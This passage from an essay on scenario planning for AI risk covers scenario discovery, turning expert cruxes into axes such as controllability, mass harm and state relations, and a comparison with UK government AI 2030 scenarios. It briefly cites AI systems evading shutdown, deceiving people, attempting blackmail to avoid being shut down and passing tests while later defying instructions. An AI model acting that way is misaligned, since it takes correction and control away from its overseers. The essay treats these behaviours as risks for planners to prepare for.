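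Planners choosing from a fixed list of policies should therefore generally use regret. An absolute threshold is better for finding futures in which every option does badly, because planners then need a new option, such as the emergency team in the same example.

People may also disagree about how much harm is acceptable. *Discovering plausible energy and economic futures under global change* describes a version of scenario discovery that handles several outcomes at once, so users don't have to agree on a single threshold. A simpler check is to repeat the analysis with a stricter and a looser threshold, and keep the conditions that appear each time.

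### Density is not a probability

A density of 83% means that the policy failed in 83% of the runs inside the box, not that it has an 83% chance of failing there, because the analyst chose which futures to run. A lopsided set of scenarios can mislead planners even when no computer is involved. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* notes that 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios used by the US Federal Emergency Management Agency were about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

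Experts can add probabilities after the analysis. In the testing agency example, the plan fails in 83% of runs inside the smaller box and 6% of runs outside it. If the experts accept those rates, an expert who thinks the world has a 40% chance of ending up in the box should expect a 37% chance of failure, while one who thinks it has a 5% chance should expect a 10% chance of failure. If the government would accept a risk of up to 20%, the two would give it opposite advice, so whether the world will end up in the box is a crux for the decision.

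### Would a simple model do?

Scenario discovery requires a model, which is the most serious obstacle to using it for AI. The water district already had a model that it used for routine planning, but no model of AI's effects on society has a comparable record of use. A common reply is that the model only has to show what follows from each set of assumptions, not predict the future, so a simple model filled with rival experts' inputs may be enough.

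We can test this with the formula for the arrival of the Automated Coder, which has three inputs: how much AI speeds up programmers today, how long that speed-up (minus one) takes to double, and how large the speed-up must become. Suppose an agency needs 12 months to set up safety testing, and its policy fails if the Automated Coder arrives sooner. The table shows the number of months until the Automated Coder arrives, using values from the last section, including METR's low estimates of today's speed-up and Kokotajlo's higher one. Each range covers a required speed-up of 20 to 32 times.

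| Speed-up today | Doubles in 2 months | Doubles in 3.5 months | Doubles in 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 13.1–14.6 | 23.0–25.5 | 32.8–36.4 |
| 2 times | **8.5–9.9** | 14.9–17.3 | 21.2–24.8 |
| 4 times | **5.3–6.7** | **9.3–11.8** | 13.3–16.8 |

Using only the two ends of each range gives 18 futures, and the policy fails in the six shown in bold. A box with a speed-up of at least 2 and a doubling time of 3.5 months or less contains eight futures and all six failures, so its coverage is 100% and its density 75%. The box sets no limit on the required speed-up because that value never changes whether the policy fails. Kokotajlo's own values give a wait of 21 months, so a planner who used only that forecast would have found no problem.

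The result holds up fairly well if the threshold changes. If the agency needs 18 months, the policy fails in 12 futures. The same box then has a density of 100% and a coverage of 67%, so its two inputs still describe most of the failures.

Changing the equation alters the results more. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the 12-month policy fails in eight futures. The best simple box no longer includes a condition on today's speed-up, only a doubling time that starts at two months. It contains six of the eight failures and no other futures, so its coverage is 75% and its density is 100%.

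Changing the policy has a similar effect. Suppose the agency drafts emergency rules now and can bring them into force within six months of AI making programmers six times as fast. With the original equation, this policy fails in the six futures with a two-month doubling time and in no others. Today's speed-up doesn't matter, because the six months start only when AI reaches the sixfold speed-up. If the agency uses the emergency rules as a backup for the 12-month plan, both fail in four futures.

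The reply is partly right. Eighteen small calculations were enough to find a weakness and suggest a better policy. The doubling time also appeared in every box, which makes it a stronger candidate for an axis than today's speed-up. But the formula covers only timing, so it omits failures such as tests that don't work, companies that evade them, or a new government that repeals the rules. Adding more experts' values for the same three inputs would not add these failures.

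A planner can reduce this problem by building two or three small models, each based on a different camp's view of how the world works, and running the same policies through all of them. Sharing a single model among many organisations would be riskier. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* warns that policy groups relying on versions of one model could all be misled by the same omission.

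The dependence on the policy is harder to avoid. For a planner with one decision, it is an advantage, because the scenarios show where that decision could go wrong. A government that publishes scenarios for twenty departments would have to test a range of policies and look for conditions under which many of them fail. It would probably also need separate scenarios for policies with unusual weaknesses.

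Scenario discovery can also miss failures that depend on a balance between inputs. PRIM's boxes limit each input separately, but the agency's policy fails when the doubling time is short relative to the number of doublings still needed. *Thinking Outside the Box* (ter Horst, 2025) evaluates algorithms that can draw slanted boundaries. These may fit the failures better, but "doubling time plus half the testing time is below a certain number" would be a hard axis to write a story about. If no ordinary box has good coverage and density, it may be better to define a new input, such as the number of months between a warning and the harm, and use that as the axis.

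Scenarios found this way at least leave a record that others can check, including the policy, the threshold and every run. That record doesn't show whether people who use the scenarios make better decisions. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) examined that question with experiments and interviews in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*.

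## From a ranked list of cruxes to a small set of axes

A planner who has used several of these methods may have thirty or forty candidate questions but room for only two or three axes. Many of the questions overlap, and most are too narrow to support a scenario. Nobody seems to have tested the sequence below as a whole, but each step fixes a specific problem with the list.

1. Merge cruxes that express one underlying question. If people who knew the answer to one would no longer care about the other, the two belong together.
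2. Draw the remaining questions as a small diagram and look upstream. A question whose answer affects several others usually makes a better axis than any of them, because a writer can work out much of the story from it.
3. Remove anything the user of the scenarios controls, and add it to the list of options.
4. Keep narrow observable events as signposts.
5. Compare the options at both ends of each remaining axis. If they keep the same order for every decision on the list, drop the axis.
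6. Describe both ends in terms that each camp accepts as possible.
7. Check that the combinations of positions are consistent.
8. Decide how many axes to keep.

An upstream cause that works only through one effect can never be a more informative axis than that effect. In the four-node diagram, for instance, automation of AI research scored lower than takeoff speed. Automation would be the better axis only if it also drove something else the planner cares about, such as jobs.

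Step 5 comes before step 6 because the careful wording in step 6 takes time. The planner should repeat step 5 afterwards, since the new wording may make the two ends of an axis too mild to change the order of the options.

### From the 2023 cruxes to three axes

The table sorts some of the questions from the 2023 study of skeptics and concerned experts, all due to resolve by 2030.

| Question | Where it goes |
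|---|---|
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | Control |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | Control |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | Control |
| Superforecasters expect technology capable of causing extinction by 2100 | Mass harm |
| Two major powers declare war and fight for at least a year | Relations between states |
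| An international AI safety body includes the US and China | Relations between states |
| The US government requires tests before deployment | Options, if the user is the US government |
| Alignment researchers or superforecasters change their minds | Signposts |

The first three questions depend on how hard advanced AI is to keep under human direction, which makes a better axis than the events themselves. A theoretical solution would suggest that control is fairly easy, but the self-copying result is harder to interpret. One concerned participant, alias Ume, would lower an estimate of catastrophe from 60% to 3% if evaluators found these abilities, reasoning that a model willing to demonstrate them would probably be aligned. Rosenberg and colleagues presume that events like these tend to occur together, but they did not measure how strong the correlation is. Merging the three questions into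 one axis is therefore a judgement, and a planner should check it with a new survey.

The question about progress in lethal technologies suggests a second axis, how easily AI could do mass harm. The median skeptic would put the chance of catastrophe at 0.75% if the answer were yes and 0.19% if it were no, while the median concerned participant would stay at 25% either way. The participants' arguments help explain the difference. One skeptic doubted that a disaster elsewhere would destroy Iqaluit, a town in northern Canada, because people can reach it only by air or sea. A concerned participant replied to this kind of argument that an AI could first win public support for a world in which few people lived out of reach. Each camp has its own places on the shortlist, so the axis can stay even though only the skeptics find the question informative.

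War and the international safety body suggest a third axis, relations between states. Both groups' medians move in the directions one would expect. The concerned group's estimate would be 40% after a war and 19% without one, and 17% with the safety body and 22% without it. (An appendix to the study shows the opposite directions for these two questions, apparently because someone swapped the rows.)

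The questions about peers changing their minds had some of the highest scores, but they can't be axes because they don't specify the evidence that would change those minds. A skeptic with the alias Gus made the same point about following the alignment researchers' lead: "It would in reality depend on why they are changing their mind." The planner can ask forecasters what would most likely have persuaded these people, then add the answers to the list of candidates.

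Step 3 depends on who will use the scenarios. Testing rules are an option for the US government, but a foreign government or an AI company can't choose them and should treat them as an uncertainty.

### Describing the ends

The events that suggest an axis are often poor choices for its ends. For example, both groups gave a theoretical solution to alignment only a 5% chance by 2030, so using it as the easy end of an axis would make half the scenarios depend on something few people expect. A better easy end is one where developers can find and correct most failures through ordinary testing.

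Skeptics can accept the hard end as possible without expecting a catastrophe. One skeptic, under the alias Blake, put the risk at about one in a thousand, but also said that current safeguards did not seem sufficient and that better ones might not arrive in time. A reasonable working rule is that the median member of each camp should give each end of an axis at least a 10% chance.

War fails this rule, since the skeptics gave it a 2% chance. Intense rivalry would probably pass, but the war question's score doesn't apply to it, so the planner has to ask for new probabilities. The planner can usually make war a separate scenario.

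*The Scenario Culture* (2019) observes that scenarios often mix levels, such as the size of a carbon tax, with events, such as a ban on a fuel. Levels usually make better ends for an axis because a single news story is less likely to settle them.

| Axis | One end | Other end | Possible signpost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Ordinary testing catches most failures | Systems pass tests and later act against instructions | An AI tries to evade shutdown when nobody has told it to |
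| Mass harm | Killing millions still takes a state's resources | A small group or one AI system could do it | Experts conclude that small groups could make a pandemic pathogen |
| Relations | Rival governments accept common tests | They hide results and race | The US and China join or leave a shared safety body |

A signpost should be much more likely at one end of an axis than at the other. Suppose an unprompted attempt to evade shutdown has a 60% chance of occurring by 2030 if AI is hard to control and a 20% chance if it is easy. Starting from even odds, such an attempt would raise the probability that AI is hard to control to 75%, while reaching 2030 without one would lower it to 33%.

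### Which axis survives the licensing decision?

The agency in the earlier example should license early unless it thinks warning signs are more than 75% likely to come before serious harm. To test the three axes, the planner has to say how each would change the losses or the chance of warning signs. The assumptions here are invented:

- An AI that is hard to control may hide its faults until it can do serious damage, so warning signs have a 15% chance if control is hard and an 85% chance if it is easy.
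- The licences themselves cost 30 units, and all other losses are harm. Harm is a quarter smaller if mass harm is difficult and a quarter larger if it is easy.
- Rivalry between states adds 40 units of damage from foreign AI systems, which a domestic licence can't prevent.

The table gives the expected losses with slow progress, and with even odds of warning signs except in the first two rows.

| Position | License early | Wait | Better option |
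|---|---|---|---|
| Control is easy | 31.5 | 23.5 | Wait |
| Control is hard | 38.5 | 86.5 | License |
| Mass harm is difficult | 33.75 | 41.25 | License |
| Mass harm is easy | 36.25 | 68.75 | License |
| States cooperate | 35 | 55 | License |
| States are rivals | 75 | 95 | License |

Only the control axis changes the order of the options. It does so because easy control raises the chance of warning signs to 85%, above the agency's 75% threshold. If easy control raised it only to 70%, licensing would be better in every row and no axis would pass this test. The mass harm axis would also pass if its difficult end cut harm by more than 40%. A planner who gets these figures from experts should check how close each axis is to passing or failing.

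At even odds, learning whether control is easy or hard would be worth 4 units to the agency, compared with 10 for learning directly whether warning signs will come. An agency with only this decision to make should probably use warning signs as its axis. The upstream question of how hard control is would be more useful to a government that must also decide how much to spend on alignment research or whether to let AI run its power grid.

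An axis that fails for one decision can matter for another. Suppose the government could pay 15 units for defences that would halve the damage from foreign AI. The defences would save 20 units if states are rivals and nothing if they cooperate. They would be worth buying only if states are rivals, so relations between states would belong among the axes for this decision.

### Combinations, and how many axes to keep

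Three axes with two positions each have eight combinations. The easiest way to check them is to take the axes two at a time, which gives 12 pairs of positions. For each pair, the planner asks whether both positions could be true in the same world. If a pair is impossible, the planner can drop every combination that contains it.

Two compatible positions can still appear in an impossible story. *Polyscene* gives an example from its version of the Shell exercise. A united oil cartel can impose an embargo and later split, but the embargo can't remain in force after the split. Methods that check only combinations of drivers describe an end state and leave out the events leading to it. In an AI scenario, a writer might have states break off relations in 2028 while their joint inspections continue until 2030. Somebody should check each story year by year for such contradictions.

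The planner also needs to know how often the positions occur together. If two opposite corners of a pair of axes are both improbable, as with automation and takeoff speed, the second axis adds little. If only one corner is improbable, the planner can keep both axes and leave out that corner.

Adding axes covers more possible futures but can add scenarios from which users learn little. *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets* (Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues, 2024) found this trade-off in an assessment of six sets of global scenarios. A reasonable test for a new axis is whether it changes how the options rank in a decision when the existing axes do not. The licensing agency needs one axis by this test, while a government with many decisions may need three.

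Three axes don't require eight stories, because four can include every pair of positions:

| Scenario | Can developers control AI? | Could a small group do mass harm? | Do rival states cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | No |
| 2 | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | No |

The four combinations left out have the same property, and they include the world in which everything is favourable. *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, 2016) suggests choosing between such sets by considering both where policies are vulnerable and how much the scenarios differ. The two sets here are equally varied, so the planner should choose the one in which more of the candidate policies fail. That will often be the set in the table, since it includes the worst combination.

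With three positions on each axis, covering every pair of positions from different axes takes at least nine stories. Two positions are therefore usually enough, unless a middle position would favour an option that does badly at both ends.

Even prominent scenarios are worth checking for variety. Carlsen, Eriksson and Dreborg, in *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, found that the storylines behind the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's emissions scenarios could have been more diverse. A planner with a simulation can also search directly for a varied set. *Scenario search* reports that this produced more diverse, plausible and comprehensive scenarios than a matrix did, though it tested the method on only one model, a simple simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated.

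### When the methods disagree

The methods can suggest different axes even when nobody has made a mistake, because each ranks questions by something different:

| Method | What it looks for | What it favoured in the earlier examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked cruxes | Answers that would change beliefs about catastrophe | Control, war and lethal technology |
| Influence diagram | Shared causes and overlaps | Takeoff speed and detection |
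| Sensitivity analysis | Inputs that change a model's output | How quickly software improvements get harder to find |
| Scenario discovery | Conditions under which a policy fails | How quickly AI's boost to programmers doubles |

Lempert (2013) cites a review that found "methodological chaos" in scenario planning. Lempert thinks the variety is partly useful, because users have different needs, and partly a result of confusion about what scenarios are for. Rankings of cruxes can differ for the same two reasons, so the planner should check whether two rankings concern the same outcome and the same years before trying to reconcile them.

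The clearest conflict in the table is over speed of progress. The last three methods favour questions about speed, while the 2023 cruxes hardly mention it. This is partly because the models either predicted dates or tested a policy that could fail only by being late. But the 2023 questions also missed part of the dispute. Rosenberg and colleagues sorted the participants' written disagreements into four areas: whether AI will advance far enough in time, how often it would acquire goals that lead it to kill everyone, whether killing everyone will remain hard, and whether people will respond adequately. The control and mass harm axes cover the second and third areas, and the axis for relations between states covers part of the fourth, but none of the three covers timing.

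The low scores for near-term questions about AI's abilities therefore don't show that timing is unimportant. A planner could write a better question, such as how many years will pass between AI that matches people in most mental work and AI that no longer depends on people. After scoring it, the planner should apply the test in step 5.

If a conflict remains, the planner should usually settle it by what matters to the decision. A crux that changes beliefs but not how any options rank can help people judge how likely each scenario is, but it need not be an axis. An input that changes a model's output but not any choice can take a range of values within every scenario. The most awkward case is a condition that makes a policy fail but that no expert named as a crux. Experts may all be equally unsure about it, so the planner should keep it if it could turn out either way.

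The results of scenario discovery also depend on the algorithm. In *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026) show that PRIM, CART and a version of PRIM that first rotates the data divide the same artificial data in different ways. The failures in that data form a tilted four-sided region, which ordinary boxes fit badly. An algorithm that draws slanted boundaries did no better overall than PRIM and CART. Planners should run at least two algorithms and trust the inputs that appear in every set of results. They can also run PRIM on many randomly altered versions of the data to check whether a condition depends on a few unusual runs.

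### Signs of a bad axis

Some axes only restate optimism and pessimism. One end has safe AI, wise governments and shared wealth, and the other has the reverse, so users learn only that good futures are better than bad ones. The three axes above could have the same problem, because each has a more pleasant end. The set of four scenarios reduces it, because three of them each have exactly one thing wrong and suit different policies. It also helps to include a drawback at the pleasant end. For example, an AI that reliably obeys its developers could also reliably obey a dictator.

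A planner who looks only at averages can easily miss that nobody believes in one end of an axis. A group split between 1% and 99% might call the middle of an axis most likely, although none of its members expects it. The planner should look at individual answers and ask who would defend each end. If nobody would defend one of them, the axis needs a different end, or the unlikely event can have its own scenario.

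Without signposts for an axis, users can't tell which scenario they are approaching. Two people from opposed camps should be able to name at least one event in the next few years that would be more likely at one end of the axis than at the other. If they can't, the ends may be worded too abstractly, as with "AI has real goals" and "AI has no real goals". Those ends could instead describe what an AI system would do when its instructions conflict with something it has learned to pursue.

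If two axes always move together, the planner should merge them or narrow one to the part that varies independently. For example, if rivalry between states nearly always makes AI harder to control because companies skip tests, the control axis could cover only the technical difficulty that remains after thorough testing. The planner should ask again for the probabilities of the four corners after any major event, since axes that were independent when the group chose them may not stay independent.

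## Do crux-based axes beat workshop-chosen ones?

The evidence is indirect. It comes from a set of AI scenarios made in a workshop and now old enough to check, research on scenarios in other fields, and a comparison of AI forecasting questions. A planner needs to decide what makes one set of axes better than another before weighing this evidence.

### How to judge a set of axes

Decision quality matters most. Researchers can measure it by having people choose a policy using the scenarios, then assessing how that policy would do in a range of futures that the scenario writers didn't select. Judging the policy by its real outcome is less reliable, because a bad choice can turn out well by luck.

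The next standard is whether the axes covered what later happened. An axis does badly if events go beyond one of its ends or combine features of both. But an axis with vague ends can cover almost anything, so a judge should also ask how much it ruled out.

Independent teams with the same brief should also arrive at similar axes. If two teams each picked three axes at random from the same twelve candidates, they would share two or more only about 13% of the time. An overlap of two is therefore some evidence that the choice doesn't depend on who made it, though the evidence is weaker if both teams have read the same books.

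Credibility to users is easier to observe, because people either use the scenarios or ignore them, although popular scenarios can still mislead. The time required differs greatly. The 22 participants in the 2023 study of AI skeptics and concerned experts spent a total of about 1,200 hours on it, if the average time per participant was close to the median, not counting staff time. A six-hour workshop with ten people takes 60 person-hours.

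Researchers seldom apply such standards. *Simulation-Based Generation and Analysis of Multidimensional Future Scenarios with Time Series Clustering* notes that little work evaluates scenarios after they are generated.

### The UK government's scenarios for 2030

GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) describes five futures that the office prepared for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. GO-Science consulted experts between April and September 2023, overlapping with the crux study in April and May, so both exercises drew on roughly the same state of knowledge.

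The office combined workshops with morphological analysis, a technique for checking which outcomes can occur together. More than 70 experts contributed. They and the staff listed 27 uncertainties, grouped them into five, and described two extreme outcomes for each group, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Staff removed those that seemed implausible or incoherent, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting. None of the five includes new action by the UK government, because officials were meant to test policies against these scenarios. GO-Science also left out any largely favourable future.

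The office scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on every axis:

| Scenario | Open access | Safety | Capability | Cooperation between states | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI "Wild West" | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

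Both scenarios with open access have low safety scores, and all three with controlled access have high ones (the correlation is −0.94). If a policy fails in both open-access scenarios, an official can't tell whether open access or low safety caused the failure. No scenario shows a few companies keeping tight control of unsafe AI, the case that worried many of the concerned experts in the crux study. Cooperation never rises above 3, so officials also can't use the set to see how a policy would do in a cooperative world.

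These gaps appeared when the office cut the 32 combinations of the five axes down to five, so the axes themselves didn't cause them. A crux-based method could leave similar gaps unless someone checks the final set for missing pairs.

### What each exercise found in 2023

The table compares the UK axes with median POM scores from the crux study, giving the concerned group's score first and the skeptics' second.

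| Uncertainty | UK scenarios | Crux study |
|---|---|---|
| Can people keep AI safe and under control? | An axis | Self-copying AI: 1.35% and 0.90% |
| Do states cooperate or fight? | An axis | War between major powers: 2.04% and 0.00% |
| How capable does AI become? | An axis | Coding: 0.48% and 0.00%. Robotics: 0.46% and 0.00% |
| Who has access to the best models? | An axis | No question title mentions open models |
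| How widely do people use AI? | An axis, which includes jobs | No question title mentions business use or jobs |
| How easily could AI do mass harm? | Partly covered by misuse, under "use" | Lethal technologies: 0.00% and 0.45% |

The two exercises agree on control and relations between states. The workshop added access and use, while the crux study highlighted lethal technology, the subject of the skeptics' second-best question. Most questions about AI's abilities scored low in the crux study, but GO-Science treated those abilities as one of its main uncertainties.

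Much of this difference comes from the purpose of each exercise. Rosenberg and colleagues asked what would change people's estimates of existential catastrophe. GO-Science was writing for departments that deal with schools, employers and public services. Jobs matter a great deal to those departments, even if nobody's estimate of extinction depends on employment. If the crux study had asked about unemployment in 2030, its list would surely have been different, so the table is not a fair comparison of the methods.

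Economic questions can still matter when the interest is in catastrophe. McCaslin and colleagues found that a question about revenue from deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, had an average POM of 1.68% among their superforecasters. It ranked third among their interview questions, ahead of one about AI that seeks power.

### How the two lists look in late 2026

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, revises the earlier set. The office decided that its uncertainties still covered the main questions and made small changes, such as separating job losses from the use of AI, because AI can spread widely without replacing many workers. The office was judging its own work, but the topics do seem to have lasted.

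The endpoints of the axes held up less well. In 2023 the low end for capability was AI limited to "call and response" under human oversight. By 2026 AI agents were completing long tasks with little supervision, so GO-Science moved the whole scale up. Even the new low end is AI substantially more capable than the systems of mid-2026. That low end also has AI in 2030 supporting scientific discoveries but unable to drive breakthroughs by itself, which is already out of date for mathematics.

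The access axis had a different problem, because it tied access to investment. Its open end combined strong open models with small companies, low investment and modest computing needs. GO-Science now reports that an open model typically matches the best closed one after about three months, yet spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. Strong open models, from one end of the axis, therefore exist alongside heavy spending, from the other. A planner could have avoided this by treating access and investment separately.

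Some of the changes brought the UK scenarios closer to the cruxes. "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" became "Take-Off", which describes closed, highly capable systems with hidden goals, and its safety score fell from 4 to 1. Another new scenario has strong international cooperation. But the only scenario with very open access still has weak security.

Some of the cruxes have also stayed more useful than others. The mathematics question is no longer useful for an axis, but the questions about control are still unresolved. GO-Science cites tests in which AI systems deceived people or tried blackmail to avoid being shut down, and says no known method reliably makes a model follow its operator's intentions. The list's clearest omission is access. Chinese open models have ended America's uncontested lead in AI, and a planner working only from the 2023 cruxes would have had no axis for this.

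On coverage, the workshop was better than the cruxes at choosing topics but worse at describing the ends of each axis. Someone with the 2023 crux scores could have used them to improve the UK set, mainly by separating unsafe AI from open AI, but not to replace it.

### Studies from other fields

In climate research, Lloyd and Schweizer (2014) compared intuitive logics, the tradition that includes the workshop method, with cross-impact balance analysis. In the second method, experts judge how each outcome of one factor would help or hinder each outcome of the others, and an algorithm finds the combinations of outcomes that are consistent with each other. They argue that this method is more objective in several senses. Another team can at least rerun the calculation and see which judgements led to each scenario. But experts still choose the factors, and their argument isn't evidence that anyone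 makes better decisions with the results.

Parker and colleagues tested scenarios from scenario discovery on users in two experiments, and also interviewed decision-makers. Users liked scenarios that were more accurate and simpler, even when this meant combining several inputs into one, but mainly when the combined inputs were similar in meaning. For example, they would probably accept an axis that combines rainfall with temperature, but not one that combines rainfall with interest rates.

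In the interviews, experts found scenarios from qualitative methods easier to understand and most useful for working out what a problem involves. They thought simulation-based scenarios contained more relevant information and were more useful for seeing trade-offs and making choices. This suggests using a workshop early and a quantitative method later, although the interviews are evidence of what people found useful, not of whether they chose well.

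Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, did measure choices. Participants had to recommend a fishery policy that balanced income against the health of the fish stock. Parker, one of the researchers, describes the design in Maven's Notebook's *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios* (2023). Participants could explore 18 of 79 possible policies, all with fairly high expected value. The researchers had designed five of the 18 to be robust, meaning they did well across many futures. They randomly assigned each participant to a computer display that presented the future either as scenarios or as forecasts with probabilities.

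Both groups explored the options in similar ways and were equally good at finding policies with high expected value. The scenario group chose the robust policies significantly more often, largely because its members paid more attention to the worst futures. Someone choosing at random from the 18 policies would pick a robust one 28% of the time. People in the forecast group were more likely to say they had pictured a single future and planned for it.

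This is good evidence that scenarios can change decisions, at least in a task where someone has already built the model and worked out which policies are robust. It doesn't show which axes to use, because the experiment compared scenarios with forecasts, not with other scenarios. Parker adds that psychologists have rarely studied scenarios, since few people make decisions of this kind, their time is expensive, and the tasks are hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

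Newer tools may make such studies cheaper. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) proposes a panel of experts simulated by an AI model, followed by a cross-impact analysis. A researcher could run such panels repeatedly and see how often their results agree. But if one model plays every expert, agreement may only reflect that model's assumptions.

### Why the ninefold result doesn't settle it

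McCaslin and colleagues found a ninefold advantage for interview questions over platform questions, but no workshop had chosen the platform questions, so the result doesn't show that cruxes beat workshops. They scored individual questions by how much the answers would change estimates of extinction risk. They did not turn the questions into axes, write scenarios from them or give the scenarios to a decision-maker. A question can score very well and still make a poor axis. The superforecasters' top question, with an average POM of 6.34%, was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale without an effective response. If that were an axis, half the scenarios would contain the disaster that most planners are trying to prevent.

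### What each side can claim

The best argument for workshops is that people use the results. GO-Science says that departments across government have used its scenarios to test policies and that there is regular demand for them. Officials who helped build a set of scenarios have a reason to defend it and already know what it means for their work. They would have neither advantage with a table of POM scores from 22 strangers. But officials could also take part in a crux exercise, by listing the decisions and helping to describe the ends of the axes.

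Workshops also cover more subjects. The 27 uncertainties in the UK exercise include professional skills, public trust and supply chains, which a workshop can list even if experts don't disagree about them. Parker warns that groups can also lose ideas, because people stop producing their own while discussing someone else's. Group discussion can also make people more overconfident. Maven's Notebook reports a simple remedy, having everyone write down their ideas alone before the group discusses them.

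The main argument for crux-based axes is that other people can check why they were chosen. GO-Science documents its method better than most workshops do, but its methodology chapter doesn't give the split of the experts' votes or their reasons for preferring five combinations to the other eight, so a reader who disagrees has nothing to recalculate. Anyone can use the crux study's data to test whether the ranking holds with a different mix of camps, one participant removed or a different measure.

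The scores also show when a prominent dispute is irrelevant to the larger question. Mandatory testing of AI, for example, had no value as a crux for the median member of either group, though a workshop would very likely have called it both important and uncertain.

This advantage is greatest when the planner has a specific decision or question in mind. If a government wants one set of scenarios for every department, breadth probably matters more, and a workshop is the more sensible place to start.

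### Can cruxes reveal a mistake that everyone shares?

A common objection is that a search for disagreement will miss any future that all the experts wrongly dismiss. Whether it does depends on what they are wrong about.

Suppose every expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and the chance of some event at 2%, but would raise the chance of catastrophe to 50% if the event happened. Because they all agree, asking whether the event will happen has no value for narrowing disagreement. The question still has a POM of about 3%, which is higher than the median for any near-term question in the 2023 study. If the event's real chance were 40%, the POM would be about 19%, so the experts' shared mistake would make the question look much less important than it is. A planner who ranks questions by value of information could still find it.

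However, the method fails completely if the experts wrongly agree that an event doesn't matter, because the event then scores zero. It also fails if nobody thinks of the event.

The mathematics question looks like a case of this kind, since both groups thought AI was unlikely to solve a famous problem by 2030 and expected to learn little from the answer. But forecasters should expect some unlikely events to happen. Both groups gave medians of 20% or less on 21 of the study's 37 questions. Those medians add up to roughly 2.6 expected events for the concerned group and 1.2 for the skeptics, so one surprise among the 21 is about what they predicted.

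The earlier forecasting tournament provides better evidence of a shared mistake, because experts and superforecasters both gave low probabilities to the AI progress that followed. The 2023 groups may also have underestimated progress, since hardly any of their top cruxes concerned its speed.

GO-Science's workshop-chosen axes had an advantage over the crux list, because they included an axis for capability whose high end covered AI that improves itself. But the office counted a scenario as plausible if the experts it consulted generally felt that it could happen, so a future that all of them dismissed would also have been excluded. The office tried to allow for this by adding "wildcards", more radical outcomes, to its discussion of each uncertainty.

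Planners using either method can write down what every camp takes for granted, ask outsiders which of these assumptions look weakest, and build one extra scenario in which one of them is false. For a set of scenarios written in 2023, "AI won't do original mathematics before 2030" would have been a good candidate.

### A fair trial

A direct test would give a workshop team and a crux team the same decision, such as whether to license advanced AI models this year. It could run as follows:

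1. An independent group fixes the options, the outcomes that count and the scoring rules. It also prepares a varied set of test futures and keeps them sealed, so that neither team can design its axes around them.
2. The organisers draw both teams' experts at random from one pool and give each team the same number of hours. Each team delivers three axes, with a description of both ends and the reasons for choosing them.
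3. One writer, who doesn't know which team produced which axes, turns each set into four scenarios of equal length and detail. This matters because, as Parker points out, vivid details can make a story seem more likely than it is.
4. The organisers randomly assign officials to the workshop scenarios, the crux scenarios or a plain briefing with no scenarios. The officials don't know which method they are testing. They choose an option and may propose new ones.
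5. The independent group opens the test futures and calculates how each choice would do in them.

The fishery experiment is a good model for the scoring. According to its project page, *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Center for Climate Systems Research), the researchers planned to measure how often people identified the successful strategy. An AI scenario trial could count how often officials choose an option that does well in most of the test futures. With about 100 officials in each group, it would have a good chance of detecting an increase from 40% to 60%. Detecting an increase to only 50% would take nearly 400 per group.

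The trial would need several teams per method, and adding officials would not make up for having too few. With one team per method, it would compare only two sets of axes, and the better set might have come from cleverer people. Three teams per method would be a reasonable minimum. If the method made no difference, the three crux teams would have only a 1 in 20 chance of taking the top three places. Using several would also show how often teams with the same method agree on axes.

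A blind trial can't test the workshop's main strength, which is that officials feel the scenarios are their own, because officials in the trial don't know where the scenarios came from. The organisers should also follow some officials who took part in each exercise and check a year later whether they still use the scenarios. After two or three years, judges who don't know which method produced each axis can assess how well the axis covered what happened.

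Planners could begin with a much quicker test by asking people from both camps to score GO-Science's 27 uncertainties in the same way as the 2023 cruxes. At ten minutes per uncertainty, scoring would take each person four and a half hours, and the broad topics would first have to be turned into precise questions. The results would show whether access to models or public trust would change anyone's estimate of catastrophe, and so whether the crux study lost much by leaving them out.
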